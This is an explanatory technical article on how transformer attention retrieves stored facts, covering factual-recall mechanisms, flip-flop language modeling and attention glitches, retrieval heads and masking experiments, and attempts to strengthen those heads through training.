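# How attention fails to find stored facts under distribution shift and in long contexts

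## How attention routes a question to a stored fact

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, adding one of them to the text, and repeating the process. Its answer to a factual question can come from the text it was given or from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In both cases, the model relies on attention, the operation that lets one part of a text draw information from another.

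Attention does not always retrieve the fact needed to answer a question. A model may correctly identify where a passport is after reading a one-page note, but get it wrong after reading a hundred pages that contain the same sentence. It may also give a fact when a question is worded one way but miss it when the wording changes. It is often hard to establish whether attention caused these errors, so we start with how retrieval happens when it works.

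### Queries, keys and values

Most current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes little more than the token itself. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. A sentence on page one can therefore influence an answer on page nine only through attention.

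The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working side by side. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer and six layers; GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 48 layers in its largest version. Each head derives three shorter vectors from the vector at a position. The query encodes what the position looks for, the key what it offers as a match, and the value what the head passes on if the match succeeds. For a position with query q, looking back over positions 1 to n (its own included), the head computes

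sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The attention score sⱼ measures how well the query matches the key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one.

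To show the arithmetic, this example uses the text "The passport is in the drawer. The lamp is on the shelf. Where is the passport?" and treats each sentence as if it filled a single position. The question is at position 3 and has the query (2, 2, 0, 0), so d is 4 and √d is 2. The first number in each value pushes the answer towards "drawer" and the second pushes it towards "shelf".

| Position | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
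|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passport, drawer | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (1, 0) |
| 2. Lamp, shelf | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 1) |
| 3. The question | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |

The output is (0.844, 0.114), and the model answers "drawer". Position 1 is the evidence, the statement that holds the correct answer. Its score margin over position 2 is 3 − 1 = 2. The ratio between their weights depends only on this margin and equals exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. The weight on position 1 also depends on how many other positions share the total, so attention on a fact can decrease as a text grows, an effect known as dilution.

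### Two stores

In the passport example, the answer is in the first store, the context, and attention copies it from there, largely through a small set of heads known as retrieval heads. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested where such an answer comes from with a prompt that stated a dog's name, Pepper, and then asked for it. Jumle also ran an otherwise identical prompt with the name Rocky and copied internal vectors from the first run into the second, one site at a time. Copying the vector at "Pepper" moved the answer all the way from Rocky to Pepper, while copying the vector at "dog" in the question had no effect. The test covered only seven facts and two small models.

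A fact stored in the weights does not appear in the text, so attention cannot copy it from there. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) recall such facts. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple".

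A model begins recalling a fact at the subject's name. A name often spans several tokens, and because a position can attend only backwards, the last token of the name is the first that can draw on all of it. Early attention gathers the name there, and feed-forward layers then add information about the subject stored in their weights. Geva and colleagues observed this by converting the vector at that token into a ranking of vocabulary words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words, on average, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Disabling ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

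The rest of the sentence, "is owned by", must meanwhile reach the final position, where the model produces its answer. Geva and colleagues traced this with attention knockout, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that softmax gives those positions a weight of zero. The probability of the right answer fell by 35–45% when they blocked the final position from attending to the words outside the name, and by up to 60% when they blocked it from attending to the name. The second effect came in later layers, which suggests that the final position takes in the requested relation and then uses it to query the name.

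That last step usually carries the answer itself. For 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the model's final answer above every other word. In the vector at the name, the same word ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads pick out the answer rather than just forwarding the vector. Some of the knowledge is also stored in the heads. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked the name directly to the answer.

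Later studies keep this outline but complicate the details. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that the model reaches an answer by adding contributions from different heads. Some heads attend to the name and extract facts about it, while others attend to the relation and promote every plausible answer of that type, such as every country. The right answer scores highest because both groups promote it. The heads that attend to the name can also promote irrelevant facts. One promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studied two newer models with eight billion weights each. It found that retrieving a typical fact takes several layers, often not adjacent ones, and that a second set of layers can usually retrieve the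 same fact. The relative contributions of attention and feed-forward layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more at the name than the feed-forward layers do.

Prompts with a date add another path. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has different answers in 2010 and 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) found that, for most queries, the year reaches the answer both through the vector at the name and through direct attention from the final position to the year.

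The context and the weights can compete when each supplies an answer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identifies separate sets of components for each. In its experiments, a model first answered questions from its weights. Raising the attention on the answer in the context and disabling key feed-forward layers made the model answer from the context instead.

### Routing and extraction

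Routing determines which position receives attention, while extraction covers what the head takes from that position and what later layers do with it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this distinction follows from the mathematics of a head, in which queries and keys determine the attention weights and a separate pair of matrices determines what information the head moves.

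Either the scores or the values can fail, and the wrong answer alone may not show which. In the example above, swapping the scores of the passport and the lamp changes the output to (0.114, 0.844), and the model answers "shelf" because it attended to the wrong sentence. With the original scores, weakening the passport's value from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0) changes the output to (0.084, 0.114). The model again answers "shelf", even though the passport sentence receives 84% of the attention.

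Experiments on real models can separate an item's address from its content. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found that the attention weights of one group of heads carried an address and almost no content. They gave models short stories about objects in boxes, with a swap between two of the boxes. They then replaced those heads' attention weights in one story with the weights from a second story, and changed nothing else. When the second story called for a different position, the logit (the raw score behind a word's probability) of the object at that position in the first story rose by 6.79. When the stories differed only in their objects, the logit of the second story's object rose by only 0.26.

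Extraction is a common point of failure in at least one simple task. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) had 15 models read a series of letters and report whether each matched the letter two, three or four places back. When a model missed a match, its most important heads had attended elsewhere in only 7–16% of cases. In 41–57% they attended to the right letter but produced an output that pointed to the wrong answer, and in 27–43% they produced the right output but later layers lost it. When a model instead reported a false match because the same letter stood one place too near or too far, attention had nearly always gone to that neighbour. Even then, a simple classifier could usually tell from the model's internal vectors that the match was at the wrong distance, so Gong places the fault in how the model uses what it has found. Matching letters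 is very different from answering questions about the world, but the study gives reason not to treat every retrieval error as an error of attention.

The separation is less clean in trained models than in theory. In *Progress on Attention*, preliminary work from the AI company Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs that where information moves and what information moves are coupled. They regard explaining why models attend where they do as the main unsolved problem. Models also seem to need to learn routing before they can store many facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and saw a long plateau before any knowledge of individuals appeared. When they gave a new model the attention weights of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

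### Three conditions that strain retrieval

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those it was trained on. Zucchet and colleagues included a mild version in their test. A model might learn a person's birthplace from "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai" and then have to supply the city in a sentence pattern it had never seen for that person. Only the request form, meaning the wording and layout of the request, has changed.

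In a long input, the sentence about the passport is somewhere in a hundred pages of other material. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) notes that accuracy commonly falls well before a text reaches the maximum length a model accepts.

In a long continuation, most of the model's input is text it wrote, because each token it produces becomes input for the next. Suppose a user gives a starting balance and asks for a month-by-month forecast. After twenty pages of working, the model needs the starting balance again, but its own intermediate figures, some of which may be wrong, are now between that number and the final position.

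These conditions overlap. A very long input is also a distribution shift if the training texts were mostly short.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Accuracy shows that a model fails and under what conditions, but not where the fault is. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Without the retrieval check, the same scores would have looked like a failure to find the evidence.

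Attention weights recorded while a model runs give more direct evidence of the mechanism. In a test with one relevant document among twenty, *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found that certain heads gave the relevant document more weight when the model answered correctly than when it erred. This correlation doesn't show that weaker attention causes errors, because a hard question could cause both. Niwa and colleagues note more generally that a head can change what it attends to without affecting the answer.

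Attention measurements also depend on which heads a study records and how it combines them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) found that averaging weights over all heads can be quite inaccurate for identifying which text influenced an answer. Weighting the heads by how well they predicted the effect of deleting text worked far better. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds that attention weights miss heads that transform what they read instead of copying it. Whether a model attended to the evidence can also depend on whether attention is measured by rank or by absolute weight. In a path-following task in *DySCO* (2026), accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the context grew. Retrieval heads still ranked the right item in the top 5% at most steps, but the absolute attention on it declined.

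Researchers can establish cause by changing something inside the model and observing the effect on the answer, but the results of these interventions can mislead. Information may already have spread to other positions before the layer where a knockout applies, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths, so a component can matter even if removing it changes little. Results can also depend on the method. In the Qwen-based models, Choe and colleagues saw almost no effect when they severed early attention in one way and a clear effect when they blocked its output outright.

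Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so their knockouts show what successful recall depends on, but not what goes wrong when recall fails. To show that routing caused an error, researchers have to start with wrong answers, shift attention to the evidence and check whether the model then answers correctly. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) describes such an attempt with models that had to remember sounds over several turns of conversation. Shifting attention towards the relevant turn corrected almost none of the failures, whereas restoring the model's internal representation corrected most of them. The paper concludes that misrouting was probably not the main cause. But the experiment changed attention only in the last layer, and a routing error in an earlier layer could already have damaged the representation.

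## The smallest test: remembering one bit

Ordinary questions make attention hard to study because a model may misinterpret the question, recover the fact by another route or have memorized the answer already. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) removed these complications with a five-symbol task in which the model only has to find the most recent value of a single bit, 0 or 1, in the text. Transformers learned the task but still made occasional errors on unusual inputs. This result is the main controlled evidence for the claim that attention retrieves facts unreliably.

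### Write, ignore and read

A flip-flop string alternates instructions and bits. The instruction "w" (write) stores the bit that follows it. The bit after "i" (ignore) has no effect, and the bit after "r" (read) must match the most recently stored bit. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read. So "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is legal, but "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is not, because the last write stored a 1.

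Here is a longer string worked by hand, with the final bit left for the model to supply:

| Instruction and bit | w 1 | i 0 | r 1 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 0. The obvious shortcuts of picking the most recent bit, the most common bit or the first bit written all give 1. The model has to find the latest write, however far back it is, and copy the bit beside it. It can't get the answer from its weights, so the task tests only retrieval from the context.

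A small transformer can do this perfectly in principle. Liu and colleagues designed one by hand with two layers and one attention head in each. The first layer marks every write and the bit after it. In the second layer, the attention score of symbol j in a string of T symbols is c × (m + j/T), where m is 1 for marked symbols and 0 for the rest, and c is a constant. The string above has 14 symbols. The bit of the latest write is symbol 8 and scores 1.57c, the bit of the older write is symbol 2 and scores 1.14c, and the last ignored bit is symbol 12 and scores 0.86c. The mark separates writes from everything else, and the position term separates the new write from the old one. But in a string of 512 symbols, the bits of two consecutive writes have scores that differ by only 2c/512, so c must be very large before softmax gives the later one clearly more weight.

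### Scattered errors on rare strings

The training strings had 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions and their bits. Each instruction had an 80% chance of being an ignore, a 10% chance of being a write and a 10% chance of being a read. Liu and colleagues tested the models on sparse strings, with 98% ignore instructions, and on dense strings, with 10%. A training string contains about 26 writes, a sparse string three or four, and a dense string about 115. The latest write is often more than a hundred symbols back in a sparse string, while in a dense string it is close but surrounded by many other writes.

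This is a mild distribution shift. The symbols, the rule and the length stay the same, and the training mix could produce such strings, though very rarely.

The main model had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million weights. It and nearly all the other transformers made no errors on new strings from the training mix, but they made scattered errors on sparse and dense strings. Liu and colleagues named these errors attention glitches. The error rate varied between runs that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training data. It also rose and fell during a single run while performance on ordinary strings stayed flat. The errors did not cluster at one distance from the write.

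An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a much older design, did better. It reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, so a new write can replace the old bit, and the model never has to search for the current one. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 weights on a twentieth as much data, and it made no errors on sparse or dense strings in any of 100 runs.

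Liu and colleagues counted any accuracy below 100% as a failure, because longer computations chain many such retrievals. If each retrieval succeeds 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 is fully correct only about 37% of the time.

### How attention can miss the latest write

The transformers erred on both sparse and dense strings. A model that looked only at the last few symbols would fail on sparse strings but do well on dense ones. The transformers also answered most long-distance reads correctly, so Liu and colleagues looked for subtler causes.

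One possible explanation is that attention is too soft. When scores are bounded, the largest share of attention that any one position can receive shrinks as the string grows. This dilution need not change the answer, because weight on ignored symbols is harmless if their value vectors add nothing to the output. Weight on other writes can still cause errors, so dilution is a more plausible explanation for failures on dense strings, which contain over four times as many writes as the training strings.

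The other possible explanation is that attention puts most of its weight on the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analysed a model with one layer and one head, in which the number that encodes position grows steadily along the string. The attention score then includes a term a × i × j, where i is the query's position, j is the key's position and a depends on the learned weights.

Suppose that a is 0.0001, that a write's content adds 20 to its score, and that the only write is at position 1. For a query at position 100, the write scores 20.01 and the query's own position scores 1. For a query at position 500, the write scores 20.05 but the query's own position scores 25, so most of the attention goes to a symbol that stores nothing. If a is negative, this doesn't happen, but in a long string with one write at the start and another just before the end, the older write scores higher. Only a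 value of exactly zero works at every length, and training on strings of limited length does not force a to be exactly zero.

Liu and colleagues saw this drift in a one-layer model they trained on strings of 500 symbols. They tested it on a string of 834, with two writes near the start. Queries soon after the second write attended to it correctly. Later queries drifted away from it, and those at the end attended to recent symbols that held no information.

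Sharper attention helps with dilution because the right position already has the highest score, but it makes confident misrouting worse. In the example at position 500, doubling every score raises the wrong position's attention weight from about 140 times the write's to about 20,000 times.

The evidence for both causes comes from proofs and very small models. Liu and colleagues also examined attention patterns in six-layer models, but they did not shift attention in those models to see whether the errors disappeared. The patterns could also be misleading, since some models gave the most weight to the wrong symbol and still answered correctly. For the large models, Liu and colleagues measured only lost accuracy, so "attention glitch" describes a suspected cause of those models' errors.

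### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a fix. Training on rare strings worked best by a wide margin. When the training data mixed ordinary, sparse and dense strings in equal parts, errors fell sharply on all three, but only 6 of 25 runs produced no detected error. This fix removes the distribution shift rather than making the model better at handling one, so it depends on knowing in advance which rare inputs will matter.

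More training on the ordinary mix helped much less. Using three or ten times as much data, or as many training steps, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Model size had no consistent effect.

Attention-sharpening regularisation adds a penalty during training when a head spreads its attention weights widely. One version penalises their entropy, −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + aₙ ln aₙ), which is zero when one position has all the weight. The weights in the earlier passport example (0.844, 0.114 and 0.042) have an entropy of 0.52, while weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have an entropy of 0.11. Sharpening reduced errors about tenfold but did not reliably eliminate them.

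Some sharpened one-layer models concentrated their attention on a write near the start of the string, even when a newer one followed. Liu and colleagues suggest that training overemphasises early positions because every later position can attend back to them. We would expect this failure if sharpening strengthens wrong choices as readily as right ones.

Other changes helped more with one kind of string than the other. Strong embedding dropout, which randomly sets half of the numbers in the input vectors to zero during training, cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Position encodings that stay fixed during training helped most on dense strings. The best models combined several of these changes but still made errors.

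### The conjecture about hallucination

Liu and colleagues suspected that attention glitches also occur in large language models and cause some of their hallucinations. They limited this claim to answers that contradict the text given to the model, and noted that false statements about the outside world may have nothing to do with attention glitches.

They offered a small test in plain English as support. Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats an apple or a banana, and the model has to say whether the light is on. Larger models did better, but every model became less accurate as the story got longer. The largest, GPT-NeoX, had 20 billion weights, and all of the models are now several generations old. The test measured only accuracy, so a model that misunderstood the game would look the same as one that attended to the wrong sentence.

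Liu and colleagues presented the link to hallucination as a hypothesis and left testing it to others. Researchers cannot easily isolate the part of a large model that performs such a retrieval, or control what the model saw in training.

### Later architectures

Flip-flop strings have since become a standard test for new kinds of attention, many of which change how a model represents position. In rotary position encoding (RoPE), the usual method, position affects an attention score only through the distance between query and key. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) instead lets a head measure position by counting only certain symbols. If the head counts only writes, the latest write is always at position one, no matter how many uncounted symbols follow it. This method made fewer errors than existing encodings on both ordinary and shifted strings.

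*PaTH Attention* (2025) makes the score depend on the symbols between query and key. Each symbol contributes a matrix that can weaken or remove part of an earlier key, so a new write could in principle erase the feature that the query would have used to find an earlier write. The paper compared the method with RoPE and two other alternatives: stick-breaking attention, which allocates weight starting from the newest position and moving backwards, and the Forgetting Transformer, which learns how fast to lower the scores of older positions. All the models had one layer and two heads.

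| Method | Errors, training mix | Errors, sparse | Errors, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

Guessing would give 50% errors, so the first three methods did little better than chance on sparse strings. But they had not fully learned the ordinary strings either, whereas the six-layer transformers of 2023 had. The table shows what one layer can learn with each method, and it is weak evidence of how often a deeper RoPE model would fail.

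The Forgetting Transformer cannot suppress a recent item without also suppressing everything before it. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026), a separate project from the 2023 study, removes this limit by letting a later symbol discard a recent item and keep older ones. Small models that used this design succeeded on flip-flop strings in every run.

Recurrent models do not always perform this task perfectly. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, tested Mamba-2, a modern design that, like an LSTM, carries a fixed-size memory forward. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) had proved that models of this family can represent the task at any length. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, Zhou's one-layer model got 96.25% of longer strings entirely right, and the two-layer model got 99.05%.

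Zhou then added an "undo" instruction that restores the bit stored before the latest write. With ten undos in a row, the two-layer model's accuracy fell to 41.10%, worse than guessing. The model had often learned to flip the current bit instead of recovering the earlier one. That shortcut works when the two bits differ, and it rarely failed on the isolated undos in the training strings.

Success on flip-flop strings is also a poor guide to how well a model can look up one fact among many. The model only has to recall one bit, always from the newest write, so designs that favour recent text or overwrite their memory have an advantage. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 small architectures on 16 tasks, including flip-flop strings without the sparse or dense shift. On a task that required storing many pairs of symbols and returning the partner of a given symbol, softmax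 attention had a clear advantage and LSTMs struggled. The new method in *First Passage Attention* failed a similar lookup task in every run, while ordinary softmax attention succeeded in every run. The new method's mechanism for discarding old information had suppressed the first-layer attention that links each value to its key. Removing the mechanism from that layer restored success in all 15 runs.

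## The heads that copy facts out of the context

The smallest flip-flop models had only one or two heads that could look up the stored bit. Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that many of the studies below use, has 1,024 heads, most of which don't fetch facts. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) devised a way to find the heads that do, which they called retrieval heads.

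### Scoring a head

Wu and colleagues' method relies on the needle test, in which a model has to retrieve one statement hidden in a long text. One of these statements, or needles, was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The surrounding text was unrelated, and the researchers checked that the models could not answer from their weights, so a correct answer had to come from the context.

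A head gets credit for a token of the answer if the position with its largest attention weight is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. Its score in one test is

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle, g is the set of tokens the head copied, and the bars count the members of a set. Suppose the needle is "in the top desk drawer", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly:

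| Token written | Where the head attends most | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| in | "in", in the needle | Yes |
| the | "the", in another sentence | No |
| top | "top", in the needle | Yes |
| desk | "drawer", in the needle | No |
| drawer | "drawer", in the needle | Yes |

This head copied three of the five tokens, so it scores 0.6. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model. The tests used three different needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions in each text. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

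Only 3–6% of heads passed this threshold in models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). Between 45% and 73% never copied anything from the needle.

The score doesn't measure how much attention the needle receives. A head that gives the right token 4% of its attention gets the same credit as one that gives it 90%, provided no other token gets more. A high score therefore doesn't rule out dilution. The score also misses heads that find a fact by its meaning and don't copy it word for word.

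In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored heads differently, by adding up the attention from the words of a question to the relevant documents. They used 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. When they masked their 32 heads, removing those heads' contribution to the model, it failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, possibly because the new score also captures heads that locate the fact while the model reads the question, before there is anything to copy.

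### What masking does

Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads a few at a time. At first, the model might include the sandwich in its answer but leave out Dolores Park. With more heads masked, it made up fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's score by up to 23.1%.

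Using texts of about 32,000 tokens, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, chose heads by how much attention a question's words gave to its answer. They compared these heads with random heads from the same layers, which is fairer than using random heads from any layer because some layers matter more than others.

| Model | Heads masked | Score before | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked (median) |
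|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

With 16 heads masked, most of the drop in both models' scores was specific to the retrieval heads. Masking 64 random heads lowered Llama's score by 34 points, so its fall to 7.1 with 64 retrieval heads masked overstates how much its performance depends on those heads in particular.

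Ma and colleagues also looked at how these heads find an answer. When a word from the question appeared in the text, Llama's retrieval heads gave 8.99% of that word's attention to the position just after the match, compared with 0.38% for other heads. For the question "Where is the passport?", such a head would attend from "passport" in the question to whatever follows "passport" in the text. Qwen2.5's retrieval heads attended to the matching word itself.

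### Answers from the weights

Masking the heads that copy text had little effect when Wu and colleagues asked the Mistral model for an immediate answer on three tests, including MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. They attribute this to the answers coming mainly from knowledge in the feed-forward layers. This fits the recall process that Geva and colleagues traced, in which early feed-forward layers add information at the subject's name. Attention still has to carry the answer to the final position, but heads other than the copying ones may do this.

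Masking the retrieval heads greatly hurt the model's performance when it reasoned in writing before answering. Each reasoning step draws on the question and on earlier steps, which are both in the context. With the heads masked, the model often overlooked details stated in the question.

Masking can also harm answers to knowledge questions. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that masking lowered a Llama model's average accuracy by 22 points on MMLU-ProX, a harder, multilingual version of MMLU. The loss was only 9 points on MLQA, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question. In one language, accuracy on MMLU-ProX fell to 0.8%, far below what guessing would achieve on a multiple-choice test. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so this result is weak evidence of whether it still had the knowledge.

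### How stable the set is

Retrieval heads largely survive further training. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions that developers had trained further for chat or longer texts, and the heads' scores had a correlation above 0.8. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, as expected, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily and head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another.

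Even two models with the same design can end up with different heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared models trained from different random starting weights and found that heads in the middle layers varied most. The finding is about heads in general, but retrieval heads are often in the middle layers. For example, *DySCO* used retrieval heads from layers 17–20 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B.

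The heads also vary with the task. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that the heads used in question-answering tasks were quite different from those used in a task that required citing the right document.

The active heads change from one token to the next within a single answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying rule to each token separately instead of averaging over whole tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical token, but 238 different heads copied at least once.

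Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each token with the 20 heads that scored highest on average. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.35 between the active heads and the top 20, and 0.28 between the active heads at consecutive tokens. With 13 heads active, about nine are in the top 20 and about six stay active for the next token.

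Extending the fixed list to the top 100 heads lowered similarity to 0.12. This value implies that the longer list includes nearly all of the active heads, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it misses most of them. If 13 heads are active, their similarity with a list of 100 cannot exceed 13/100, or 0.13. By the same calculation, the list includes over 90% of the active heads in each of the other four models. The active heads therefore seem to come mostly from a stable pool of about 100, with different heads active on each token.

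Lin and colleagues also tested whether other heads could take over the copying. For each token, they ran the model once to see which heads were copying, masked those heads, and had the model write the token again. This reduced accuracy on the needle test far more than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list. As they masked more of the active heads, others from the top 20 began copying, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero once 20 were masked.

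The design explains part of this gap. The experiment masked heads that had just copied the right token, whereas a head on the fixed list may have been inactive at that moment. The needle was also a long random string, and one wrong character counted as failure. In a more practical test, each model answered questions using only the parts of the text that five chosen heads attended to. Choosing the heads again for each retrieval raised accuracy from 39.8% to 45.6% in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 42.8% to 38.4% in a smaller Llama model. Accuracy changed by less than two points in the other three models.

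### Company filings in three models

If each task relied on its own heads, damaging a few of them would affect only some kinds of questions. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this on three models with seven to eight billion weights each, using eight tasks that required extracting facts from companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each task, they ranked the heads by a question-focused score like that of Zhang and colleagues, masked the top ones, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

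Within each model, masking the heads for one task generally harmed performance on the others too, which suggests that the tasks share heads. The models differed in which task's heads caused the most harm when masked. After adjusting for the number of heads masked, the results in one model explained only 2–15% of the variation in another. The models were more alike in which tasks were harmed most, with 18–59% of the variation shared. Some kinds of fact may therefore be harder to extract once retrieval is weak, whichever heads a model uses, but this pattern is tentative because it comes from only eight tasks and three models.

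Anand and colleagues then put the heads' original outputs back into the damaged model. This recovered much, and sometimes nearly all, of the lost probability of the right answer. Restoring the outputs of random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not. The retrieval heads' outputs therefore carry information that the model needs for its answer.

### Why a necessary head may not be the faulty one

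A model that depends on a few dozen retrieval heads can lose most of its ability to use a long text if those heads are damaged. Some methods save memory by discarding some of the keys and values from earlier text, and Wu and colleagues suggest that some of these methods lose facts because they discard what the retrieval heads need.

Damaging these heads can make a model get facts wrong, but an undamaged model's factual errors may have other causes. Anand and colleagues repaired damage that they had caused, so their experiment doesn't explain ordinary errors either.

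Attention recorded during ordinary errors, with no heads masked, is more relevant. Wu and colleagues found that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which often receives attention when no other token is useful. When the model repeated the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attended to that part. Both patterns fit a routing failure, though they are only correlations.

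A model can also fail when its retrieval heads find the right item, as in the path-following task from *DySCO*. Attention to that item also fell in the model's other heads. *DySCO* uses the retrieval heads' rankings to raise the attention scores of the top-ranked text in every head, which improved results on several harder long-text tests. In such cases, the retrieval heads reliably identify the evidence, but too little of its information gets through.

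### Training the heads

If retrieval heads are a weak point, strengthening them might help. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tried this in *From Interpretability to Performance* with a method called RetMask. They masked a model's retrieval heads and had the masked and intact versions answer the same requests from real chat users. They then trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those of the masked version.

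The training used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the model's starting probabilities. It needed no human ratings or long texts. The requests averaged 64 tokens, and the answers averaged 495.

Ma and Okazaki tested the results on HELMET, a benchmark with seven types of long-text task. To check whether the retrieval heads mattered, they also trained models with rejected answers from other sources. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on inputs of 128,000 tokens:

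| Source of rejected answers | Average of all seven | Recall | Citing sources | Ranking passages | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 95.13 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 95.44 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |
| Other heads masked | 47.19 | 96.69 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 94.19 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 |

RetMask raised the average by 2.28 points, but training against a smaller model's answers raised it by half as much. Summarising improved most, but masking other heads improved it even more, so that gain depended little on retrieval heads. The clearest benefits specific to RetMask were in citing sources and ranking passages, where the model has to refer back to particular documents, though scores on both tasks stayed low. Simple recall, the task closest to the needle test, was already near its maximum and barely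 changed.

Training changed the intended heads. In Llama, the average retrieval score rose by 0.051 for the 40 masked heads and by 0.001 for the others. This doesn't prove that stronger retrieval heads caused the improvement, because the same training changed both the scores and the answers.

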